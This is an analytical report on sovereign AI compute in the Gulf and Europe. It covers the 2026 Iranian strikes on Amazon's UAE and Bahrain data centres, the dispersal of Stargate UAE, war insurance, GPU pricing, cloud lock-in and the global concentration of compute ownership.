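The war with Iran made it easier for the UAE to get American chips, but it also showed how vulnerable the country's data centres are to attack. The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In the first days of March, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and some of the data stored there was permanently lost.

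### How Amazon's UAE region failed

Amazon's UAE region has three availability zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes such zones as separate data centres that back one another up if one has a fire or a power cut.

On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects that struck the data center" started a fire in one zone, according to an Amazon notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters shut off the mains power and the generators. Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept working because it can survive the loss of one zone. About 18 hours later a second zone lost power, and S3 began to fail, as did the database service DynamoDB and many services that depend on the two. Customers could no longer start new virtual machines anywhere in the region, although existing machines in the third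 zone kept running. This sequence comes from IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a monitoring site's copy of Amazon's notices.

The two zones were lost 18 hours apart, not simultaneously as TeleGeography says. S3 still worked during that time, so customers could have copied their files abroad. Many probably saw no need, because Amazon did not confirm the drone strikes until a day and a half after the first hit. Until then, it described the second failure as a "localized power issue".

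In Bahrain, a drone struck close to one of Amazon's buildings and knocked out one zone. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon was warning of a prolonged disruption. Amazon's buildings had structural damage, and in some cases water from the fire-fighting caused further damage. The outages affected banks and payment services, according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

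Customers who kept backups in another region could rebuild their systems there and redirect their users. Red Hat, a software company that runs a service on Amazon's cloud, told its customers to do this, "ideally in Europe" (*AWS Outage*, 2026). Customers without such backups had to get their data out through whatever still worked. By 3 March they could save and retrieve new files in the UAE, but access to many older ones depended on repairs to the buildings.

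### How long recovery took

On 2 March Amazon expected recovery to take "at least a day". On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, or any data held only in Bahrain, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

Bahrain fared worse because the attacks there continued. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported a second disruption in late March, and the loss of another zone in April took the whole region offline. A ceasefire that month didn't last. ICT Business, citing the conflict monitor ACLED, reported that Iran fired on two more sites in Bahrain in July, hitting one at Askar on the 18th and 21st and one at Zallaq on the 24th. European satellite images showed damage at both.

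The UAE region had not fully recovered by September either. Its third zone had worked normally in early March, but the notice copied on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* lists it among those still affected, without explanation. Amazon was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised an update within months. Customers in Bahrain would have to wait until early 2027 for one.

*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes a notice in which Amazon said most customers had by then resumed operations in other regions. The company didn't say how many customers had lost data.

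### The threat to Stargate UAE

At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as "legitimate targets". The list included Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia, as well as G42, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

On 3 April, a Revolutionary Guard general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video about Stargate UAE, the cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) reported that the video moved from a blurred satellite view of the desert to sharp night-time footage of the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". Iran threatened to strike if the United States attacked Iranian power plants.

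Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. Reuters wrote that the location had not been public, but Epoch AI had been following the construction in satellite images since 2025, so secrecy would not have protected it. The base's air defences may also cover the campus, but the campus is near one of the places in the UAE that Iran most wants to hit.

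Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the first phase was no longer called Stargate. The change may be unrelated to Iran, because OpenAI has also dropped the name from its newer projects.

### Spreading out the campus

The original plan put all 5 GW on one 26-square-kilometre site. Reuters reported in The Straits Times on 11 September that the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection.

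Officials were considering building some of the data centres underground, and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, partly in Ras Al Khaimah, which is much closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. The protection of solid rock is probably worth the shorter warning of an attack. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

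G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. This doesn't contradict the report, because the first phase is going ahead and G42 did not deny that the rest might move.

Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost, but dispersal is bound to be more expensive. Each site needs its own grid connection, substation, cooling plant, guards, fibre-optic links and spare equipment, which buildings on one campus could share. Air defence is also harder to share between dispersed sites, because a battery that protects 26 square kilometres can't protect the whole country.

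Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* forecasts that hardening, anti-drone systems and backup power will raise the capital cost of new Gulf data centres by 15–20%. It's unclear whether that capital cost includes the chips, whose price doesn't depend on how well the building is protected. If the increase applies only to the buildings, the remaining 4 GW would need an extra $6–8 billion, at the $10 million per megawatt expected for Humain's next Riyadh data centre.

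4,000 MW × $10 million = $40 billion

$40 billion × 15–20% = $6–8 billion

The cost of duplicating equipment across several sites would come on top.

### What dispersal does to training

Spreading chips across several sites hardly affects inference, because each customer's request needs only a small group of them. Training a large model is harder to split up. At each of many thousands of steps, each group of GPUs uses different data to calculate how the model should change, and all the groups must combine their results before the next step.

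Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers). At two bytes per parameter, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Suppose also that the link between the sites carries 10 terabits per second and that each training step takes 10 seconds of computing.

16 terabits ÷ 10 terabits per second = 1.6 seconds

1.6 ÷ (10 + 1.6) ≈ 14%

The GPUs would spend about a seventh of their time waiting for the link. Distance is a minor problem, since light crosses 100 km of fibre in half a millisecond. Engineers can reduce the waiting by laying more fibre, sending results while the chips are still computing, or combining results less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, so training this way is well established, but it adds cost and complexity.

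Few training runs in the UAE would need more than one site. The first 200 MW can hold at least 64,000 GPUs, and Stargate UAE's full 1 GW would apparently stay on one site under the revised plan. Dispersing the data centres would mainly rule out a single run on several gigawatts, which was one of the attractions of a 5 GW campus.

### Data that cannot leave the country

According to the notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon urged customers to leave the Gulf and suggested moving to its American, European or Asian data centres, depending on how much network delay they could accept and on their "data residency requirements". Customers whose data must stay in the country can't use any of these.

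A hospital that had to keep its patient records in Bahrain and stored them only with Amazon would have lost them all, even with copies in every Amazon zone in the country. Keeping copies in every zone is normally very careful practice, but Amazon could not restore data held only in that region. A second copy with a local provider might have saved the records, although that provider's building would also be within range of the missiles.

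Governments can fix this by allowing encrypted copies of data to be stored abroad while the keys stay at home. The keys would need backups too, because the foreign copy would be useless if a strike destroyed the only set. Another option is a data embassy like Estonia's in Luxembourg. Ukraine changed its law a week before the Russian invasion in February 2022 so that government data could move to the cloud, and much of it went abroad. Gulf governments would do better to agree on such exceptions before the next attack, because moving large databases over damaged networks is slow.

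Data residency rules were already weak protection against an American warrant. The strikes show that strict rules can also make a country's data less safe, so a state that wants control of its data in wartime needs to store some of it abroad.

### Do American partners attract attacks?

Iran claimed that it attacked the two Bahrain sites in July because Amazon supported American military operations, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. One of them, the data centre at Askar, hosted Amazon's equipment, and being run by a local company, Bahrain's main telecoms operator Batelco, didn't protect it.

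TechSpot's *Iran threatens OpenAI-backed Stargate AI data center* reported that Zolfaghari's threat extended to companies with American shareholders. G42 already has two, Microsoft and Silver Lake. If G42 becomes a US company to keep its access to chips, it will fit Iran's description more closely.

A purely Emirati data centre would not necessarily be safe, because the UAE would still host American forces. Debris from an Iranian missile also set fire to a luxury hotel in Dubai. But the presence of American companies did not deter Iran from attacking Amazon, which weakens the idea that hosting them makes Abu Dhabi more secure. Hosting them may still make Washington more willing to help defend the country after an attack.

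### Insurers and lenders

Ordinary commercial property insurance excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover. According to Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), a $100 million policy that cost $250,000 a year before the war cost $5 million by April. The most cover a developer could get for one data centre fell from $3 billion to about $100 million.

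The lower limit is the bigger problem. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE cost about $6 billion.

$3 billion ÷ $6 billion = 50%

$100 million ÷ $6 billion ≈ 1.7%

The owners could have insured half the project before the war, but less than a fiftieth of it in April. Even if full cover had been available at the April rate of 5%, it would have cost $300 million a year, nearly four times what a site of that size would save from Saudi Arabia's cheap electricity. Insurance prices may have fallen since April, though the July strikes probably limited any fall.

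Many loan agreements also require the borrower to hold war insurance at all times, according to Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026). A data centre company whose insurer cancels could therefore be in breach of its loan even if its data centres are undamaged, and the bank might then be able to demand early repayment. The law firm was warning about typical contracts and did not report that any bank had done this.

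Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reported in September that negotiators are paying closer attention to force majeure clauses. These clauses excuse a party from its obligations after events beyond its control, such as war. In a data centre lease, they can determine whether a tenant must keep paying rent on a building it can't use.

The risk of attack favours state-backed companies, because Abu Dhabi can afford to risk losing a $6 billion data centre and a private developer with bank loans probably can't. One such developer, Pure DC, paused some investment decisions, according to Briefs' *Iran Hits AI Data Centers In The Gulf As Investment Decisions Slow* (2026).

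### Construction and customers after the strikes

Builders kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus during the war, after their employers took steps to protect them, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. The first two buildings were complete by 8 December, according to Nagraj. Khazna said in September that it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence, but it was looking for tenants and so had a commercial interest in saying this.

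The hyperscalers' decisions are better evidence. Around the start of September, Amazon said it would provide up to 50 MW in its Saudi AI Zone with Humain by 2028, despite its losses in Bahrain and the UAE. Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November. Nebius signed its preliminary agreement for space at Oxagon in October, although that site is on the Red Sea, much further from Iran.

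Other foreign investors are more cautious. An adviser at FTI Capital Advisors told Al-Eqtisadiah that the war had not put off local investors, but that international investors were divided between pressing ahead and waiting. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors and analysts expected Europe to gain as businesses spread their data across more locations.

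Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried and failed to create hesitation about the UAE's plans. He is right about the first 200 MW of the campus, but the partners in that phase had committed before the war. The other 4 GW is a harder test of his claim, because tenants can still choose another country. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Al-Eqtisadiah that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, the largest projects could end up as high-tech property with no servers.

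## Where the champions compete with US clouds and where they depend on them

Mistral, G42 and Humain are trying to win customers who would otherwise rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but each also has one of those three companies as an important partner.

| | Mistral | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State role | France invests, lends and buys | The national security adviser controls it; a sovereign fund holds shares | The sovereign wealth fund owns 51% and Aramco 49% |
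| Main motive | Autonomy, and keeping a French AI developer | Income after oil, and closer ties with Washington | Income after oil, and exporting AI |
| Running capacity, latest known | Up to 44 MW | Total not published; first 200 MW of Stargate UAE not confirmed as running | Total not published |
| Main customers | European companies and governments; Microsoft for compute | Abu Dhabi public bodies, Emirati banks, Microsoft | Saudi ministries; Aramco plans to join them |
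| American suppliers | Nvidia; Digital Realty as a landlord | Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Microsoft | Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Amazon |
| American tenants | Microsoft, in capacity Mistral is still adding | Microsoft; OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | Several announced, none confirmed as running |

Core42, G42's cloud company, lists more than 76,000 GPUs as "deployed/planned" in *Accelerate Your Sovereign AI Journey Today*, so the total could include many chips that it hasn't installed or even bought. Five of the seven locations it lists are in the United States. One is Buffalo, New York, where Core42 runs a cluster of AMD chips that ranked 20th among the world's supercomputers in late 2025. American investigators could demand data stored there with an ordinary domestic warrant.

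### How much the hyperscalers spend

Amazon forecasts capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Google $195–205 billion and Microsoft $170 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

$220 billion + $200 billion + $170 billion = $590 billion a year

$590 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $1.6 billion a day

Mistral's $830 million bank loan would cover about half a day of this spending. Aramco's cash and the two state loans give Humain $3.3 billion, enough for about two days. The comparison is slightly unfair because Amazon's total includes warehouse robots and satellites, and because the three US companies spend most of the money outside Europe and the Gulf. But the gap is also large within Europe, where American cloud providers were investing about €10 billion a quarter in 2025, or about ten times the cost of Mistral's €4 billion programme over a year.

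Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

13,800 chips × 14 seconds ≈ 193,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 days

At that rate, Amazon takes a little over two days to install as many chips as there are in Mistral's bank-financed purchase, though many of Amazon's are its own Trainium chips, which are less powerful than Nvidia's best.

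Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in October 2025. It is centred on a campus in Indiana that is planned to reach 2.2 GW. On paper, each chip does roughly a quarter of the work of a GB300, the GPU that Mistral uses, so the cluster was equivalent to about 125,000 GB300s. Mistral's first deployment is 18,000, and Humain Cloud's planned 35 MW would hold about 11,000 by mid-2027. Only the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, with room for 64,000 to 103,000, would be of similar size, and its main user will be OpenAI.

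The hyperscalers may not be able to keep spending at this rate. Amazon's investment exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, and Google also spent more than it took in during the third quarter. If they cut back, the champions would find it easier to buy chips but would lose the tenants they most want.

### Who holds the European and Gulf markets

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there. Their sales more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each had 2%.

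In November 2026, Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) gave almost the same shares as Synergy, citing a European Commission draft from June. The figures are so close that they probably come from the same data, so the Commission's draft doesn't independently confirm that the shares stayed the same in 2026. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) points out that American suppliers rarely publish separate European figures, so the AI boom in the United States could hide a loss of European business in their accounts.

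John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, called the American companies' investment "an impossible hill to climb" for any serious European challenger. He expected local providers to keep serving customers with particular local needs, sometimes in partnership with those companies. That seems right for the cloud market as a whole, but Mistral entered a newer part of it, renting out GPUs and ready-made AI models. Sales there were growing by 140–160% a year, and many customers had yet to choose a supplier.

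There seem to be no comparable public figures for the Gulf. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) described Saudi Arabia as a hot spot for planned openings by the big cloud companies, so Humain will face more local competition. Any market share figure for the UAE would depend on whether Core42's sovereign cloud, which runs on Azure, counts as local or American.

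### What an hour on the same GPU costs

Mistral doesn't publish prices for its compute, but Scaleway, the French provider that won the health data contract, does. The table compares Scaleway's price for Nvidia's B300, from *Choose the right GPU*, with the price at Amazon Web Services (AWS), from *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

| | AWS | Scaleway |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Eight B300 GPUs | Eight B300 GPUs |
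| Price per GPU-hour | $14.04 | €7.50 |
| Date | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Location | United States | Paris |
| Commitment | Customer reserves a fixed period and pays in advance | None; billed by the minute |
| Included | The machine with Linux; some other operating systems cost extra | The machine, with 3,840 GB of memory, 23.3 TB of temporary storage and a 99.5% uptime commitment; tax is extra |

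Suppose a company rents one eight-GPU machine for a week (8 × 168 = 1,344 GPU-hours) and a euro is worth $1.10, roughly the rate in November 2026.

AWS: 1,344 × $14.04 ≈ $18,900

Scaleway: 1,344 × €7.50 = €10,080 ≈ $11,100

The French machine costs about 40% less than the American equivalent, even though the customer can give it up at any time. AWS didn't offer the B300 in Europe under this scheme.

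Core42 also undercuts AWS. Its prices for the older H200 start at $4.00 an hour, while AWS charges $5.97 in Stockholm and London, but Core42 doesn't specify the commitment or location its starting price applies to. Spheron, which itself sells GPU time, found that renting an H100 without a commitment cost about twice as much at AWS as at Scaleway.

AWS doesn't seem to be losing customers over its prices. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported a rise of about 15% in January 2026, which took a machine with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. By August the same machine cost $47.76, or 38% more than before the January rise. Jassy said in October that customers were "gobbling up" new capacity.

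High prices at AWS help Mistral. Mistral needs $1.67 per GPU-hour to repay its banks if customers rent every hour, and Scaleway's rate is about five times that. A customer who commits for five years would pay much less than the list price, but the gap leaves room for a discount.

### What a customer loses by leaving

The hyperscalers keep 70% of the European market even though domestic GPUs are much cheaper, mainly because most cloud spending is on whole IT systems, which are hard to move.

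An insurer, for example, might have built its claims system on AWS and stored its customer records in DynamoDB, a database that only Amazon offers. To leave, its engineers would have to move the records to another database and rewrite every program that reads them. The insurer also has thousands of rules, in Amazon's format, about which employee can open which file, and its security team relies on Amazon's tools to spot intruders. When a customer uploads a photo of a damaged car, a small program starts automatically on a service that works only at Amazon. The insurer's IT staff have spent years learning Amazon's products, and it would have to pay for two systems during the move.

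From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud providers from charging customers for switching. This will make switching cheaper, but customers usually spend far more on rewriting software than on fees for taking data out.

Bleu and S3NS, the licensed clouds in France, avoid much of this work because their customers keep Microsoft's or Google's software. A ministry can change the company that runs Azure more easily than it can stop using Azure.

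Training an AI model on rented GPUs is much easier to move between providers. Engineers usually pack the program and everything it needs into a container, which runs the same way on different machines, and use free software such as Kubernetes or Slurm to divide the work among the GPUs. Core42 offers both, Mistral AI supports Slurm, and Scaleway's *B300-SXM GPU Instances* explains how to use containers and Kubernetes. All three companies offer Nvidia chips, so the program needs few changes. Copying 50 terabytes of training data over a connection that carries 20 gigabits per second would take about five and a half hours.

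400,000 ÷ 20 = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours

This helps a new supplier win customers, but it also lets those customers leave just as easily, which is probably one reason Mistral asks for five-year commitments. Customers are still tied to Nvidia, because software written for its GPUs may need a lot of work before it runs well on Amazon's Trainium or another company's chips.

Moving becomes harder again once a company uses AI agents that work with its own records. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella described a service that gives agents access to a customer's emails, meetings and documents in Microsoft 365. More than 19,000 customers already combine Microsoft's tools for building agents with its data platform. An insurer could train a fraud-detection model at Mistral, but the agent using that model might work best at Microsoft, where the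 insurer keeps its files.

### Do buyers pay more for sovereignty?

Public buyers increasingly ask for sovereignty, but there is little evidence of how much more they would pay for it. Le Monde Informatique reports that the European Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts in April 2026, worth up to €180 million over six years. Scaleway leads one of the winning groups, and Post Telecom of Luxembourg, Proximus of Belgium and the German provider StackIT lead the others. The Dutch government also signed a framework agreement with StackIT, and Denmark's railways and several Swiss federal bodies now include sovereignty in their tenders.

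These contracts are small. Those with the Commission are worth at most €30 million a year, or 0.05% of the European cloud market in 2024. The contracts also don't show whether buyers paid a premium for the sovereignty conditions, because that would require knowing the price of an equivalent service without them.

Sellers report much faster growth. Nextcloud, a German maker of file-sharing and office software, said demand had risen fivefold since the start of Donald Trump's second term. T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, said demand for its sovereign cloud had more than quadrupled since mid-2025. Neither figure comes with a starting point, and "demand" could include enquiries that never became orders.

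Large European companies seem willing to add a European supplier, which protects them if an American one cuts them off, but they are not replacing Microsoft. Amadeus and Capgemini have both made long commitments to Mistral's compute, but in a speech in October Nadella named both as large customers for Microsoft's AI products. Amadeus had bought Microsoft's most comprehensive office suite, and Capgemini had more than 50,000 licences for the Copilot assistant. He also said that Volkswagen planned to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees.

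Customers pay AWS far more for GPUs than Scaleway charges for the same chip. Some do so because their data is already on AWS and they know its tools. Others may need thousands of GPUs at once, which a small supplier can't always provide. A European provider that wanted to charge extra for legal protection would first have to overcome these advantages.

### Rival, reseller and landlord

The champions have three kinds of relationship with the American companies, often at the same time.

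The champions compete with US clouds when they bid for the same contracts. Mistral competes with all three hyperscalers to supply AI to European companies, and its case is strongest when a buyer wants to run the model on its own machines. Core42 competes for Emirati government work with a product that doesn't depend on Azure's public cloud. Core42's *Signature Private Cloud* describes a service that authorised staff host and run entirely inside the country, with ordinary computing and storage as well as GPUs. Core42 is also the only champion known to rent out GPUs in the United States, where no Emirati ministry can steer customers towards it. Humain competes with Amazon for Saudi companies that want Arabic AI, though its small cloud limits how many it can serve.

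The champions resell American companies' technology under their own contracts to varying degrees. Core42 does this on the largest scale, through its controls for Azure and a service that offers OpenAI's GPT models alongside open ones. Humain is joining Amazon's reseller programme. Mistral resells least, because it has its own models and cloud software, and the other models it offers are open ones that anyone can run.

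Reselling gives a champion revenue quickly, but the American supplier decides what the champion can sell. American export rules also affected how many GPUs an ordinary customer could rent from Core42's own service. When Core42 opened the service to self-service customers in October 2025, it said it would vet them in tiers "aligned with license conditions".

The champions act as landlords when they supply buildings or machines to American companies that deal with the final users. Khazna's work at Stargate UAE is the largest example, and most of Humain's biggest announcements would put it in the same position. Mistral took on this role in July 2026, when it agreed to supply GPUs to Microsoft. This business exists because the hyperscalers can't build fast enough. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October after outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance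 chief, Amy Hood, said Azure had grown by 48% despite the delays.

A company that leases out its data centres on long contracts has steadier income than a rival that must win customers one at a time. But it learns little about those customers, and its tenant can leave once the tenant's own data centres are ready. Mistral has the best chance of avoiding these problems because it was already selling models before it had any data centres. Humain will find this hardest because it needs tenants' money to build and has few products that would keep them from leaving.

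### What guaranteed demand does to suppliers

Supporters of government purchasing argue that a cloud company has to spend heavily before its first customer arrives, and that a large public contract can help fund it through this period. The contract also shows other buyers that the service works. In 2013 Amazon won a contract worth about $600 million to build a cloud for the CIA, which helped persuade other agencies and banks that its security was good enough.

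Scaleway won the French health data platform and a share of the European Commission's contracts in the same month, so it can already compete for public buyers outside France. S3NS also gained a place in the Commission's programme through its SecNumCloud certificate, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home. A French certification rule therefore helped a French company win business abroad, although the company uses Google's software.

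Opponents reply that a supplier with guaranteed customers has less reason to improve. Their best-known example is France's first attempt at a sovereign cloud. In 2012 the state invested in two companies, Cloudwatt, led by Orange, and Numergy, led by the telecoms company SFR. Neither found enough customers, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020. This shows that public capital and patriotic branding are not enough, but it is weaker evidence about guaranteed demand, because the state never required ministries to buy from either company.

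StackIT's history suggests that a private company can be the guaranteed customer instead of a government. StackIT belongs to the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and grew out of the group's own IT department. Before it sold to outsiders, it ran the systems of thousands of the group's shops, which gave it steady work and a demanding user. BNP Paribas or Airbus could play a similar role for Mistral by moving some of their AI work from their own machines to its data centres.

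The risk of protecting a weak supplier is greater in Saudi Arabia than in France. Several French providers now compete for the data that the law reserves for qualified clouds, so a ministry unhappy with Scaleway can switch to OVHcloud. If Humain's service were poor, a Saudi ministry would have to complain to a company its own government owns, and the officials who chose to back Humain would have reason to keep sending it work. Humain's cluster is more than 90% full, but that is weak evidence of quality unless many of its customers were free to go elsewhere.

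## Effect on the concentration of access to compute

A state-backed company can own a data centre without running it, or run one where a single foreign customer uses all the chips. Counting new owners therefore shows little about who gains access to compute.

### Five kinds of control

Control over compute can concentrate at five points: chip design, ownership of the data centres and machines, their daily operation, their use, and the legal power to cut off supplies. Suppose OpenAI needs 200 MW and can get it from either an Oracle data centre in Texas or the first phase of Stargate UAE.

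| Kind of control | Oracle in Texas | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Ownership | Oracle or its landlord | G42, probably including the chips |
| Operation | Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Main use | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Legal power to cut supply | United States | United States, though the UAE could cut off the electricity |

Abu Dhabi adds a new owner of data centres but otherwise does little to change the concentration of access to compute. A national champion has more effect when it also runs the machines and chooses the customers, as Mistral does with the compute it sells under its own name. Mistral still depends on Nvidia for chips, and on the US government allowing Nvidia to sell to it.

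*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where it operates, and notes that neither link alone gives a government control. Core42's cluster in Buffalo, for example, belongs to an Emirati group but is subject to the jurisdiction of American courts.

Chip design is the most concentrated of the five. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, puts one firm's share of AI accelerators at about 86% and Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip manufacturing at 92%. The first figure may be too high now. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports that Google has the most AI compute and relies heavily on its own processors. The champions can affect chip design only as customers, for example when Humain and G42 buy from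 AMD.

### Which countries have the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. France, the UAE and Saudi Arabia share the other 18% with every other country. The American share is rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

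Epoch tracks AI chips mainly through customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so Taiwan's export records are a fairly complete starting point. The chips are harder to follow after that because many go to a third country for assembly into servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025.

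The champions' chip counts show roughly where the three countries stand. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the processing power of one Nvidia H100, and a GB300 is worth about 2.5 of them. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026).

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
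| Mistral's first deployment, 18,000 | 45,000 | 0.2% | Partly running, June 2026 |
| Humain's November 2025 approval, 35,000 | 87,500 | 0.4% | First deliveries December 2025; number installed not published |
| Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, 64,000–103,000 | 160,000–258,000 | 0.8–1.3% | Buildings complete December 2026; chips not confirmed as running |

The shares in the table are for single companies or projects. France, for example, also has the GPUs of Scaleway, OVHcloud and the hyperscalers. But the world total has kept growing, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, as Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, every share in the table would have halved by December.

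Counts of data centres give a similar ranking. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies 13.8 GW of AI data centre capacity in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. Published expansion plans would bring the total to 48.5 GW by 2030, with 73% in the United States. China would come second with 2.5 GW and the United Kingdom third with 1.4 GW, so France and the two Gulf states could have no more than about 3% each. The 2030 total must leave out or discount most of what the Gulf governments have announced, since the Abu Dhabi campus alone is supposed to reach 5 GW.

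Other rankings overstate computing capacity. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* places the UAE second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the whole world had in May 2026, so the total must include unbuilt data centres.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global compute in September 2026, so a country that isn't on the list may still have compute.

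### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That figure is close to the share of AI chips located in the United States, but it measures who owns the compute, so it includes Amazon's machines in the UAE.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides chip makers' sales among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. Nvidia, for instance, has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half its data centre revenue, but Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to split that half between them. A significant minority of the chips goes into a category for other owners, which probably includes the state-backed companies. Epoch AI also counts rented compute as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to own almost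 nothing.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total a few weeks later at 15 million, so the five developers used about two-fifths of it. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW, as much as Humain then hoped to have in 2030.

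Use is therefore less concentrated than ownership, mainly because hyperscalers rent machines to many other companies. Those customers still depend on the owner's prices and terms. Using an AI service is also different from having access to compute. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Oxford researchers who found the necessary data centres in only 32. A company in one of the others can use a chatbot but has to rent machines abroad to train a model.

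### Can Humain reach 6% of the world total?

Humain wants to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025). Its capacity target for that year is a little over 6 GW, which would be 6% of the world total only if that total were about 100 GW.

The world's AI chips needed over 10 GW in January 2026. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the total was probably about 20 GW. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Power grows more slowly because new chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years while its power use grew 9.5-fold, so its compute per watt rose by about a third each year.

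2.5 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 1.9 times as much power each year

20 GW × 1.9^2.5 ≈ 100 GW

On that trend, the world would pass 100 GW in mid-2028, six years before Humain's deadline. The trend can't continue until 2034, because by then AI would need nearly twice as much electricity as the whole world generates today.

In a slower-growth scenario, Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep spending a combined $590 billion a year and everyone else except Humain stops building. At $29 million per megawatt for buildings and chips, that spending would pay for about 20 GW a year.

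20 GW + 9 years × 20 GW = 200 GW at the end of 2034

6 GW ÷ 200 GW = 3%

If only half the money went into AI data centres, the total would be 110 GW and Humain's share about 5.5%. Humain could therefore come close to its aim, but only if it kept building while the boom stalled almost everywhere else.

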